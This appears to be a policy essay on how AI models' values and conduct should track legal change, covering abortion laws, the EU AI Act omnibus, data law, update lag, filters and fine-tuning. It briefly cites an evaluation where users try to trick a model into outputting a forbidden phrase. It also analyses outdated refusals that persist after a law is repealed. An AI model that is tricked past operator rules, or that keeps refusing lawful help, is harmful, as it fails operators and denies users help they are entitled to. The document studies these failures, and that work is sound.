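The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that valid laws often meet the demands of morality but need not. He thought it useful to separate the two so that people can recognise a rule as law and still judge it too wicked to obey. If he is right, a new statute establishes what the law is but is only weak evidence of what is right. The third step of the argument therefore holds only for the parts of a target that concern legal compliance.

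Kolt and colleagues count it as an advantage that a target based on law updates "automatically" when legislatures act. But the target would update when a legislature passes a cruel law, just as it would when a legislature repeals one. They accept that a model that never resisted the law would also bring problems, and they mention civil disobedience as a violation of law that can be morally desirable. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly say that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to evolve.

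*Dobbs* began with a challenge to settled law. Mississippi's legislature banned abortion after 15 weeks in 2018, when Supreme Court precedent did not allow it, and the lower courts blocked the ban. Suppose a legislator had asked a model to help draft that bill. It is legal to draft a bill that courts will probably strike down, so a carefully written law-reference target would let the model help. A broader target that barred the model from promoting anything unlawful might have led it to refuse. That refusal would have hindered the people entitled to change the law, and the same target would now hinder campaigners who want to undo the bans.

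### The account of the law, the help and the moral view

A model's account of the law should change as soon as the law does. None of the positions below justifies telling a patient in Missouri that a procedure is lawful when it isn't. The difficulty is knowing when to make the change. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents act on a prediction of how a court would rule. After the Supreme Court's draft opinion leaked in May 2022, a model could reasonably have predicted that the Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 precedent. But a model that treated this prediction as current law would have started turning patients away weeks before the law changed.

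Practical help is more complicated, because a ban on a procedure doesn't ban everything connected with it. Suppose a woman in Missouri asked a model in July 2022 to book an abortion at a local clinic, explain the new ban, find out what was lawful in Illinois, and write to her state representative. Only the booking would help with an act that had become unlawful in Missouri, so the model should decline it unless an exception in the statute covered her case. It should help with the rest. Cases involving abortion pills sent from one state to another are harder, because each state may claim that its own law applies.

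A model should help both sides campaign, whatever the current law. The Fulcrum's *Pew Research Report* counted 13 states with abortion bans in 2026 and at least five with confirmed or possible ballot measures on abortion that year. A model that helped only the side whose position was already law would give that side an unfair advantage in each vote.

The case for changing a model's moral view is weakest. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) opens by calling abortion "a profound moral issue on which Americans hold sharply conflicting views", and the U.S. Supreme Court's holding is about who may regulate abortion, not whether it is wrong. Many Americans also distinguish between whether abortion is wrong and whether it should be illegal. In 2026, 41% told Gallup that abortion was morally wrong, but only 17% wanted it illegal in all circumstances. Among Republicans, the figures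 were 74% and 26%.

If a developer wants a model to stay neutral on abortion, a state's passing a ban is no reason to change that. A developer who instead trains a view into the model could have good reasons to revise it, such as a better argument or new medical evidence. A legislative vote might draw attention to those reasons, but the vote itself is not a reason to revise the view.

Hart wrote that courts have to strike a balance between competing interests when existing rules and precedents don't decide a case. Caputo (2025) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that AI models face the same problem, including the question of whose values should fill the gap. A new statute can properly affect that balance. When Nebraska's 12-week abortion limit came into force, a model asked to interpret the exception for medical emergencies should have given some weight to what the legislature was trying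 to protect, along with the patient's health. The model can do this without agreeing with the statute, just as a judge can apply a law she would have voted against. If someone asks the model whether the limit is a good one, it can give the same answer it would have given before the law changed.

Kolt and colleagues suggest a somewhat deeper commitment to law, taken from Hart. A person with what Hart called the internal point of view treats law as a standard for their own conduct, instead of obeying only to avoid punishment. A model with a similar disposition might be less inclined to look for loopholes. But Hart did not think that accepting a legal system required morally approving of it, so even this commitment would not require a model to agree with each new statute.

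#### When the law becomes more permissive

In June 2025 the House of Commons voted to stop the criminal law from applying to women in England and Wales who end their own pregnancies. The House of Lords still had to consider the bill, so the vote did not change the law, and a model's account of the law should not have changed that day.

Suppose a clause of this kind is in force. A woman past the usual time limit asks a model whether she could face prosecution for taking abortion pills, and then asks it to find someone who will supply them. The model should now tell her that she would not be committing an offence. But the clause didn't change the rules for doctors and other people, so a supplier could still be breaking the law. The model should therefore decline the second request, and it could direct her to urgent medical care instead. A legislator can vote for such a reform because prosecution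 seems cruel, without approving of late abortion, so a developer would be wrong to treat the vote as a moral endorsement.

### What else could set the target

#### Law as a lower bound

Kolt and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by treating compliance with law as necessary but not sufficient. They note that law doesn't address many moral questions and contains only a small part of a community's values. On this view, a model should normally stay within the law but also needs something else to guide it.

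When the law is only one of the things a model considers, bans and repeals affect it differently. If a legislature bans a procedure, the model has to stop helping with it. If the legislature lifts the ban, the model loses one reason to decline but may have others. For example, a company might still want its model to refuse to book a risky cosmetic procedure for a teenager after a state had legalised it. A model designed only to follow the law would help once the ban was lifted.

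The bound can't be completely rigid either. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that obeys the speed limit during a medical emergency. O'Keefe and colleagues think that how strictly an agent obeys a law should depend on the law, since it matters much more that an agent avoids murder than jaywalking.

#### Human rights as a limit

Kolt and colleagues write that a robustly aligned system would clearly not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly hurts a minority with no political power to change it. Letting each model decide which laws are too unjust to follow would undermine the equal application of law, so they suggest, among other options, using international human rights as the test.

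Under Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies that face conflicting requirements should "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights" (quoted in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026, by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions). This is weaker than a right to disobey, because the same principle requires companies to comply with applicable law wherever they operate. To "seek ways" could mean reading a bad law narrowly, or telling users that a legal restriction has shaped an answer.

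Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. The Oversight Board notes that the UN Human Rights Committee gives political speech especially strong protection under this article and considers laws that punish criticism of a government incompatible with the covenant. Article 19 permits restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as protecting national security or public health.

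On abortion, Article 19 is most useful for deciding what information a model should give. It supports explaining a ban, setting out the arguments against it and describing the law elsewhere, but it does not settle whether abortion should be lawful. The covenant never mentions abortion, and both sides appeal to rights that it contains. A human-rights limit therefore rules out certain laws but leaves most of the disagreement unresolved. Somebody also has to interpret the rights, and if the developer does so, it regains some of the discretion that the legitimacy argument was meant to remove.

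#### Public preferences

A developer could also base a model's values on public opinion instead of the law. Kolt and colleagues describe a general lack of public participation, but cite as exceptions projects that took principles for AI from public deliberation. They leave open how widely developers will adopt such methods. The polls after *Dobbs* suggest that values based on public opinion would be fairly stable. They would also differ by place, since 72% of Californians but only 46% of people in Tennessee want abortion legal in all or most cases.

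Public opinion often doesn't amount to a rule. When Gallup asked about abortion in 2026, 33% said it should be legal under any circumstances, 15% under most, 32% in only a few and 17% in none. No option had a majority and none included a limit in weeks, so a clinic's model could not use these answers to decide whether to make a booking. Law has an advantage over polls here, because a legislature has to turn such opinions into a limit that people can follow.

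#### Developer principles

A company can instead hold to its own principles regardless of the law, as OpenAI does with its red lines. Such principles work best when they are few and nearly everyone agrees with them, as with those against slavery or weapons of mass destruction. On abortion, a developer's principle would face the same objection that critics made to Gemini. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that relying on law would allow more variety in values, because a shared legal constraint would provide most of the protection, and developers and users could give their agents different values beyond that constraint.

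### Three difficult laws

The positions differ most when there is little reason to respect the law. The entries below are constructed examples of how each position would apply, assuming the developer could carry it out.

| Source of the target | Abortion limit passed by one vote | Military decree banning criticism of the leader | Rule that reverses with each government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law alone | Adopts the limit as its value | Adopts the ban as its value | Reverses every time |
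| Law as a lower bound | Stops unlawful help, keeps its other values | Complies unless the ban is clearly unjust | Changes its help, keeps its other values |
| Human rights as a limit on law | Follows the limit unless it violates a right | Does not treat the ban as binding | Follows each version that respects rights |
| Public preferences | Reflects an almost even split | Follows opinion, if people can state it safely | Changes only when opinion does |
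| Developer principles | No change | Depends on the company | No change |

#### A narrow majority

The margin by which a statute passes shouldn't matter for conduct, since a statute that passes by one vote binds people as fully as one that passes unanimously, but it does matter for values. Mitchell reports that Nebraska's adults were split 51% to 49% on whether abortion should be legal in all or most cases, with a margin of error of seven points. A model that took the 12-week limit as the moral view of Nebraskans would misrepresent about half of them. Utility control could record the split, but this would be useless for bookings. It makes more sense to take the rule of conduct from the statute and leave the disagreement as it is.

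#### A law without consent

The legitimacy argument doesn't support the military decree, because O'Keefe and colleagues make their claim about republics, and Kolt and colleagues make theirs about democratic societies under the rule of law. A developer who relies on the argument at home can't use it to justify enforcing the decree abroad.

Models should not ignore every law that an unelected government makes, because such a government also sets speed limits and dosage rules for medicines, and a model that ignored those would put people in danger. Looking at what a law requires works better than looking only at who made it. Under the human-rights limit, a model can follow the dosage rule and still write the criticism that the decree forbids, although the developer may have to consider whether this would put the user or the developer's local staff at risk. A lower bound without such a limit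 is too vague here, since the developer would have to decide alone which laws are clearly unjust.

#### A rule that keeps reversing

Suppose each new government reverses the previous one's rule on a medical procedure. If the model's values follow the law, the developer has to retrain the model to hold a new moral view after every change of power. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tend to choose against such reversals of their values, which is some reason to avoid unnecessary ones. A view that changes with the governing party is also hard to call a moral view.

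Conduct still has to follow the rule in force, and here the update lag becomes important. If the rule reverses every *T* months and the developer takes *L* months to catch up, with *L* shorter than *T*, the model is wrong for a fraction *L*/*T* of the time. A model that never changes is wrong for half of it. Following the law is therefore more accurate only if

$$L < \frac{T}{2}$$

If the law reverses every 48 months and the model is updated 12 months after each reversal, the model is wrong a quarter of the time. If the law reverses every 12 months and each update takes 9, the model is wrong three-quarters of the time, and the developer would do better not to update it. This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they often aren't. Helping with an unlawful procedure may be worse than declining a lawful one, but declining may be worse if the patient's health depends on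 the procedure.

Courts could make reversals more frequent. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge might change how every law-following agent interprets a rule, and suggest that a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. A panel would be less likely to issue an unusual ruling that changes the conduct of millions of deployed agents and is then reversed on appeal a few months later.

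## How a model is updated after a law changes, and how long it takes

The update lag is the time between when a legal change takes effect and when the affected deployed models behave accordingly. During that time, the developer has to notice the change, interpret it, rewrite the value target, change the model, test the result, roll it out, and retire older versions that still follow the old law. Whether it is worth following a law that keeps reversing depends on how long this takes.

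Work can start before the law applies, so the lag also depends on how much notice the legislature gives. If the steps take *S* days from the day the law is final, and the law applies *N* days after that day, the lag is

$$L = \max(0,\ S - N)$$

The table gives invented durations, in days, for a developer that retrains its model and for one that puts a filter in front of it.

| Step | Retraining | Filter |
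|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change | 5 | 5 |
| Interpreting it | 20 | 20 |
| Rewriting the target or the filter's policy | 10 | 2 |
| Changing the model or the filter | 30 | 1 |
| Testing | 25 | 5 |
| Rollout | 20 | 2 |
| Retiring old versions | 90 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 35 |

Developers had 128 days between the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery entering into force and the day it applied. The retrained model would come out after 110 days, 18 days early, but some customers would keep using old versions until day 200, a lag of 72 days. The filter would be ready 93 days early and would cover the old versions too. Nebraska's LB574 gave at most one day's notice. With one day, the lag would be 199 days for retraining and 34 days for the filter.

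Noticing and interpreting the new law takes 25 of the 35 days needed to update the filter. A developer that can already change its system quickly would therefore save more time by having a lawyer read bills before they pass than by improving its engineering.

In *NitiBench+*, a test of how well models answer questions about Thai law, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) counted 1,031 Acts of the Thai parliament since 2002. Of these, 55% amended or repealed an earlier statute, and the share rose from 53% in the 2000s to 65% in the 2020s. The Thai executive issued another 3,299 royal decrees and 4,440 ministerial regulations over the same period. Together, these amount to nearly one new legal instrument a day in a single country. Somebody has to check them, even though most have no bearing on what a chatbot should do.

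Developers cannot retire some old versions of their models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models that anyone may freely download, modify and deploy. If a change in the law made their behavior unlawful, OpenAI could publish a new version but could not withdraw the copies people already have, so outdated copies may stay in use indefinitely.

### Which day counts

The lag between a legal change and the model's update starts on the day the change applies, but a statute may have several dates that could be mistaken for that day. The EU's AI omnibus, a 2026 regulation that amends the EU AI Act, has several such dates.

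| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council reach a political agreement |
| 8 July 2026 | Date of the regulation |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication in the EU's Official Journal |
| 27 July 2026 | Entry into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on intimate imagery starts to apply |
| 8 January 2027 | Comments close on the draft guidelines to the ban |

Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* gives the date of the agreement, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the dates of publication and entry into force. The ban took effect later because the new prohibitions have their own start date, separate from the AI Act's older ones (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*). A model that treated "in force" as "applicable" would have applied the ban 128 days early. That would do little harm here, since there are few good reasons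 to make sexual images of someone without consent, but applying a limit on a medical procedure too early would matter more.

The last row shows that interpretation may continue after a law applies. By 2 December, the European Commission had published only draft guidelines on what the ban covers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A developer had to decide for itself what counts as consent and which images are realistic enough to be covered, and may have to revise those decisions when the final guidelines appear.

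Enforcement has a separate timetable. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reported that nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible in the EU on the first day of the ban. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national bodies that monitor compliance with the AI Act, fifteen months after the deadline. The websites' operators were not waiting for retraining to finish, so not every late response to a law is a technical delay.

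#### When a legislature postpones a law

The same regulation also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, which were due to apply from August 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the period after the political agreement, when the original date was close and Parliament and Council still had to formally adopt the postponement. The omnibus came into force six days before the original date, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the new deadlines in 2027 and 2028.

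A developer who stopped work in May was relying on a law that did not exist yet, while one who kept working until July met a deadline that was then postponed by more than a year. Neither choice was clearly wrong. A developer who expects a postponement can still do the work that will be useful either way, such as interpretation and testing, and leave retraining until the date is certain.

The omnibus did not change the 2 August 2026 start date for the duties in Article 50 of the AI Act to make AI-generated content recognisable, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. A model that learned the AI Act from texts written before the summer of 2026 would now give the right date for Article 50 but the wrong one for high-risk systems.

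#### When a court blocks a law

In September 2024, California's governor signed AB 2839, which restricted deceptive AI-generated material about candidates around elections and took effect immediately. Fifteen days later, a federal judge blocked most of it in a case brought by the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris. In August 2025, the same judge struck down both AB 2839 and AB 2655, a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such material. A federal court in Hawaii later blocked that state's law on election deepfakes.

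If a developer had rushed to train its video model to refuse parodies of candidates and finished in two weeks, the training would have helped it comply with the law for about a day. After that, the model would have refused requests that California could no longer punish. A slower developer would have had a better result, but only by luck.

A look-up tool might not have helped. When a court blocks a statute, the text normally stays in the state's legal code until the legislature removes it, so a database with statutes but no court orders would have listed AB 2839 as current law. An early court order may also protect only the people who sued, and an appeal court may lift it.

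For each rule it relies on, a developer needs to record when the rule applies and whether a court has suspended it. It also makes sense to keep a contested law in a system prompt or a filter's policy, so the developer can remove it the day a court rules against it.

### Ways of changing a model

The methods differ in speed, cost and reliability. The times and costs below are rough estimates that leave out testing.

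| Method | Time needed | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the start | Months | Very high | Old law may still dominate the training text |
| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Moderate | Side effects on other behaviour |
| Editing stored facts | Hours | Low | Related answers may not change |
| Retrieving legal texts | As long as the database takes to update | Low, plus a little per question | The model may not search, or may find the wrong version |
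| System prompt | Minutes | Very low | The model may not obey it |
| Filter trained on examples | Weeks | Moderate | Needs new examples for every change |
| Filter that reads a written policy | Minutes | Low, plus a lot per request | Mistakes with long or complicated policies |

#### Changing the weights

Retraining from the start is the only method that can give a model a fresh body of legal text. No developer would do this for one statute, though developers train new models regularly. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) suggests that waiting for the next model may not be enough. The paper tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI on 60 contract-law cases. GPT-5.2 got every case right in two categories of long-established doctrine. On the ten cases that depended on India's Specific Relief (Amendment) Act of 2018 and related recent case law, GPT-5.2 got seven right,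 Perplexity six and Meta AI five.

The Act was several years old when the test was run. The paper's explanation is "precedent overfitting", in which decades of judgments under the old rule may influence the answers more than the newer statute does. With ten cases, one more mistake moves a score by ten points, so the ranking of the three products means little. But the errors tended to reproduce the reasoning from before the amendment, as the explanation would predict. If the explanation is correct, a new model will be least reliable on laws that changed after a long period of stability, such as the abortion precedents that *Dobbs* overruled.

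Fine-tuning an existing model is much cheaper. Utility control is a form of fine-tuning, as is any other method that adjusts the weights using a limited set of examples. The main risk of fine-tuning is that training on one narrow task can change something else about the model. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) allows a direct comparison of models before and after fine-tuning, because OpenAI made the two safeguard models by fine-tuning its general gpt-oss models to classify content under a written policy.

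The larger model improved at that task, from 32.5% to 46.3% on a test where it had to classify each text correctly under several policies at once. It got worse at some other tasks. In one test, the operator tells the model never to output a certain phrase and a user tries to trick it into doing so. The original model resisted about 91% of the time, and the fine-tuned one about 80%. However, the fine-tuned model was better at keeping a password secret and scored better on a test of social bias. OpenAI does not recommend these models for ordinary chat and says it needs more research to understand the declines.

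Those losses can cause problems for a developer who combines several methods. Suppose the clinic's developer fine-tunes its model on Nebraska's new limit and puts an unrelated Iowa rule in the system prompt. If the fine-tuning makes the model less likely to follow operators' instructions, the model could apply the Nebraska limit correctly but become less reliable on the Iowa rule. A developer should therefore also retest the model on rules the update was not meant to change.

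A still narrower method is to edit stored facts. Researchers can locate the part of the weights most involved in recalling a fact and change it directly, without a training run. An edit might change the stored abortion limit for Nebraska from 22 weeks to 12. But the model may still describe a 15-week abortion there as lawful if it doesn't derive that answer from the limit. The edit also changes only a stored fact, so the model would still tend to make the booking.

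#### Retrieving the law when someone asks

A developer can give the model the current text of the law without changing its weights. This works only if the model follows that text when it differs from what the model learned in training, and the evidence on whether models do this is mixed.

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models that predict court judgments handle 31 types of statutory amendment. An amendment might widen the scope of an offence, remove one of its conditions or change the sentence. No court had ruled under these revisions, so there were often no correct answers to compare with, and the researchers worked out in advance how each revision should affect a prediction. The prediction should change if the revision makes the act lawful, and stay the same if the revision affects some other kind of act.

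The models were reliable when an amendment should leave the prediction unchanged, but struggled when it should change the prediction. Their success in the first case shows little, because a model that ignored every amendment would also pass. Han and colleagues found that large language models adapted better than the other systems only when the revision concerned sentencing. All the models did better when changes were stated explicitly than when the same changes were worded less directly, which suggests they were partly matching keywords. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a later test on Taiwanese law, summarises the problem as models falling back on outdated legal concepts from their training data. Newer models may do better, though the Indian results give some reason for doubt.

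Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested what happens when a model uses the wrong version of a law. In one case, a Thai woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused the claim because siblings were not heirs under the law in force at the time. A 2015 amendment added them. The model's answer matched the court's ruling when it was given the old text, but changed to paying the sister when it was given the current text.

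Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran this comparison on 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, across 1,670 items. They graded the answers from 0 to 10 with the scheme that Thai bar examiners use. Reading the current text of an amended section lowered scores by 0.25 points on average. The drop was 0.45 points on the 428 items where the rule itself had changed, and there was no drop on the 331 where only the wording had. Scores fell by 0.79 points for repealed sections, which had no current text to read.

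Models therefore respond at least somewhat to the text they receive. A loss of 0.45 points out of 10 is small for a changed rule, perhaps because many changes did not affect the outcome of the case or because the grading gives credit for reasoning. In a second experiment, the models had to search for the law themselves. An index of the law in force on the right date recovered part of the loss for the models that searched but none for those that did not, so a developer can't assume that a model with access to a current database will use it.

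Updating a model's legal database should mean adding the new law as a dated version and keeping the old one, because questions about past events are common in legal work. Of the Thai Supreme Court decisions these researchers checked, 67% cite law that has since changed. Similarly, in June 2023 the Omaha clinic's model would need the 22-week limit to answer whether an abortion at 15 weeks in April was lawful, and the 12-week limit to answer a question about an appointment the following week.

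#### Putting the new rule in a filter

Developers have traditionally built filters by collecting thousands of examples of acceptable and unacceptable content and training a small classifier on them. The classifier learns the policy only through these examples, so changing the policy requires new examples and more training. Some of these policies cover legal matters. Kolt and colleagues note that filters such as Meta's Llama Guard sort content into categories that include defamation and intellectual property, and the laws on both vary between countries.

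OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to read a written policy each time it classifies something, so when a developer edits the policy, the next decision uses the new version. OpenAI says that its internal version, Safety Reasoner, lets it change safety policies in live products faster than it could by retraining a classifier. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all the computing power used. To reduce this, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that Safety Reasoner should examine. But a small classifier trained before a new ban may miss content that the ban covers until it is retrained.

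Models also often misapply the policies they read. The internal version classified a text correctly under all of several policies 52.2% of the time, and OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, made from 1,000 conversations and 3,000 written policies with about 20 rules each. A model had to name exactly the rules that a conversation broke. The best of the 15 models tested, GPT-5.5, did so in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when exceptions and conditions were added, and 12.9% when the policies used invented concepts that the model could not have seen in training.

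The middle figure is probably the most relevant to law, because statutes are full of exceptions and conditions. LB574's 12-week limit is simple, but its exception for medical emergencies requires a second judgment. However, the scoring is strict: a model that finds only four of five broken rules fails, while the clinic's filter only has to decide whether to block a booking. A policy with one short rule should work much better than these results suggest.

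*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of filters that screen images, measures how long each decision takes, because a filter often has to finish before a user sees anything. A chatbot developer can spend longer on each request than a platform checking millions of uploads.

Given these trade-offs, the most sensible plan for a new ban is for the developer to start with a filter or a system prompt, which can apply the rule imperfectly from the first day, and meanwhile prepare training data for the next model. Once that model is out and the old versions are retired, the developer can simplify or remove the filter.

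### Testing before the date arrives

*PolicyShiftGuard* tests a filter on the same image under two policies that require opposite decisions. A developer could test the clinic's model in the same way before a new limit takes effect.

Published legal tests are of little use for checking which version of a law a model uses. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 of them from 19 jurisdictions, and none graded models on this. The answers also go out of date. The same group built one large part of its previous test on the statutes of 2024, and two years later 2.3% of the citations in that part no longer matched current law.

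Rolling out the change safely also takes time. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter system for AI agents in which the developer edits a copy of the active policy, rather than the policy itself, and tests the copy offline. The developer then runs the new policy in "shadow mode" on a sample of real traffic, without affecting what users see, and studies the cases where its results differ from the old policy's. The new policy then goes live for a limited share of traffic. If it fails at any stage, the old policy stays in place.

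These precautions make sense when the old policy is safe, but once a ban applies, keeping the old policy breaks the law. A developer should therefore run the new policy in shadow mode during the notice period and schedule it to go live on the day the law takes effect. The 128 days before the EU's ban were long enough for this. With only a single day, as in Nebraska, a developer has to choose between releasing an untested rule and breaking the law while testing it.

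### How Anthropic introduced content marking

Anthropic's response to Article 50 of the AI Act is one of the few updates whose stages are public. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. The AI Act had been in force since 2024, so developers had two years' notice. But the Commission published the details, in a code of practice on marking, only on 31 July 2026, two days before the duty applied, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026). A company that signs the voluntary code and follows it is presumed to comply. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed.

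Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes two kinds of mark. The first is a watermark in text, a pattern that software can detect but readers can't see, and it stays when someone copies the text. The second is a signed record attached to files such as images, using the open industry standard C2PA.

The marking duty's start date depended on when a model was launched. Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 had to support marking at launch. Systems already on the market had a transition period that ended on 2 December, according to UA.News' *EU bans non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. A developer with models in both groups therefore had to keep track of both dates.

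Of the 18 models Anthropic listed during the autumn, 14 had watermarks in Anthropic's own products, watermarks through its cloud partners, and signed records in files. These included Fable 5 and Opus 5, which were available before August. The other four were older models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) and had only one of the three. Anthropic said it was adding watermarks to the output of its earlier models.

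Many businesses use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of Anthropic, and these cloud partners were slower. For Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, the watermark was not due to reach all of Amazon's Bedrock service until 10 November, which was 100 days after the duty first applied but still within the transition period. Signed records appear only on platforms that offer Claude's tools for creating files.

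Even after the rollout, heavy editing, paraphrase or translation can remove a watermark, and a short passage may not contain enough text to detect one. Anthropic also warns that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed the content, since people use Claude to proofread their own writing. Anthropic can't carry out some of the duties itself. For example, a business that publishes a deepfake made with an AI model has to disclose that itself.

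Content marking is a product feature, not a value. It does not require Claude to prefer marked text or have any information about Article 50, and it does not affect which requests Claude will help with. On Sonnet 4.6, the watermark can become unreliable when a business changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its next word. This suggests that the mark comes from how words are picked rather than from a learned preference.

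The case is therefore good evidence about rollout, especially the extra time needed for old models and outside partners. It is weaker evidence about how long it takes to revise a value, because Anthropic did not have to find out whether Claude had changed its mind about anything or whether the change had affected its conduct elsewhere.

### Why data law reaches further back

LB574 regulates what people do, so the clinic's model can comply by acting differently. Data protection law can also apply to how a developer made the model. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data (information about an identifiable person), and language models are trained on a lot of text about real people. A change in data law may therefore affect the training data and the weights as well as the model's answers.

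Regulators have disagreed about whether model weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store any. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a stricter view in its Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone using reasonably likely means could extract personal data from it or obtain such data by querying it.

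If a model fails that test, the GDPR applies to the model itself. The Board says that if a developer trained a model on data it had no right to use, a regulator's options include a fine, an order to delete part of the data and, in some cases, an order to erase the whole model. The opinion guides national authorities, who still have to apply it to particular models.

#### Erasure requests

The GDPR also gives people the right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. A company normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two months for complex requests. Suppose a man in Dublin asks a developer to erase an old newspaper story about him. The developer can delete the story from its training data within the month, but the model has already learned from it. Training a new model without the story could take longer than the law allows, and would be extremely expensive for one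 request.

The developer's cheapest option is a filter that blocks answers about a person. This may protect the person in practice, but the information could still be in the model's weights. If the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the filter.

Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular training data. The exact method is to retrain the model without the data, which is reliable but slow. Approximate methods adjust the finished weights so that the model stops producing the information. They take much less computation, but it is hard to show that they have removed the information rather than made it harder to reach. Fine-tuning the model further or compressing its weights can sometimes bring the information back. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* gives a similar reason for caution, though its proof concerns alignment rather than personal data.

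Approximate unlearning also has to leave the model's other knowledge intact. The story about the man in Dublin may mention a judge, a company and a street, and removing every trace of the story could damage what the model knows about them. Such damage becomes more likely as a developer handles more requests this way.

#### When data law changes

Data law can also become more permissive. Orrick notes that the AI omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain kinds of bias. A developer can use that permission in its next training run, and existing models need no update. The Commission's November 2025 package also proposed separate amendments to the GDPR, so the rules for training data may change further.

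A stricter law is harder to deal with because it may affect models that already exist. If a legislature bans training on a certain kind of data from next January, a model trained in December might remain lawful, or the developer might have to withdraw it, depending on whether the statute regulates training or the continued use of the resulting model. A developer who records which data went into each model will at least know which models are affected.

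### Lagging behind a ban and lagging behind a repeal

A model that has not yet been updated helps with acts that a new ban has made unlawful and refuses help that people are entitled to after a repeal. The severity of these errors can be compared using the terms of the earlier worked example, in which helping with a request is worth *b* and breaking the law carries a penalty of *c*.

For each affected request after a ban, the lagging model scores *b* − *c* when it could have scored 0 by declining, so the loss is *c* − *b*. After a repeal, it scores 0 when it could have scored *b*, so the loss is *b*. With *b* at 2 and *c* at 10, the losses are 8 and 2, and a day of lag after a ban is four times as bad as a day of lag after a repeal. The order reverses when

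$$b > \frac{c}{2}$$

The EU's ban on making intimate images without consent is far from that point, because the images can do lasting harm to the people in them and have almost no benefit. In a clinic, *b* may be large. If Nebraska went back to a 22-week abortion limit, a model that kept turning away patients at 15 weeks could delay some of them past the new limit, and they would lose the option of an abortion.

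Models may also make the two errors at different rates. *SingGuard* (2026), a study of filters that read a written policy, tested cases where the policy differs from what the filter would assume by default. When the policy allowed something the filters would normally block, they were right 68% to 76% of the time. When the policy banned something they would normally allow, they were right only 38% to 57% of the time. This suggests that a filter with an updated policy will still miss many violations of a new ban.

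Models can also fail to adjust when a rule is repealed. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule in a written policy and deleted only that rule, roughly as a repeal would, so that the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specially trained to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. Li and colleagues conclude that the special training eroded its ability to read the rules. But they compared different models rather than one model before and after training, so something else about DynaGuard could be responsible.

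The available methods also make a ban easier to apply than a repeal. A developer can block a newly unlawful request by putting a filter in front of the model, without changing its weights. After a repeal, a filter can't undo a refusal that comes from training, because it can block an answer but can't make the model give one. Removing the filter from the clinic's system would restore the 15-week booking only if the model would still make it. Otherwise the developer has to retrain the model or rely on a system prompt telling it that the booking is now allowed.

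Developers also have stronger reasons to hurry after a ban than after a repeal. A company that breaches the EU's new prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. Regulators are unlikely to fine a company because its model still refuses something that recently became lawful, and the people it refuses may never learn that the refusal was out of date. Unless a developer sets a deadline for responding to repeals and counts needless refusals as failures in its tests, the lag after a repeal will probably be longer than the lag after a ban.

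## One global target or a variant for each jurisdiction

So far the clinic's developer has only had to keep up with Nebraska's legislature. A developer that sells one model in a hundred countries also has to decide whether to give every user the same value target or to make jurisdiction variants, which are versions of a model, or of its settings, that fit the law of one jurisdiction.

### Four designs

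A developer can apply the strictest rule everywhere, so that the model refuses anything that any of its markets bans. It can train a common core that follows only the developer's own limits, wherever the user is. It can add local restrictions to that core, usually through a filter or a system prompt that affects users in only one jurisdiction. Or it can train a separate version for each country, with that country's rules built into its weights.

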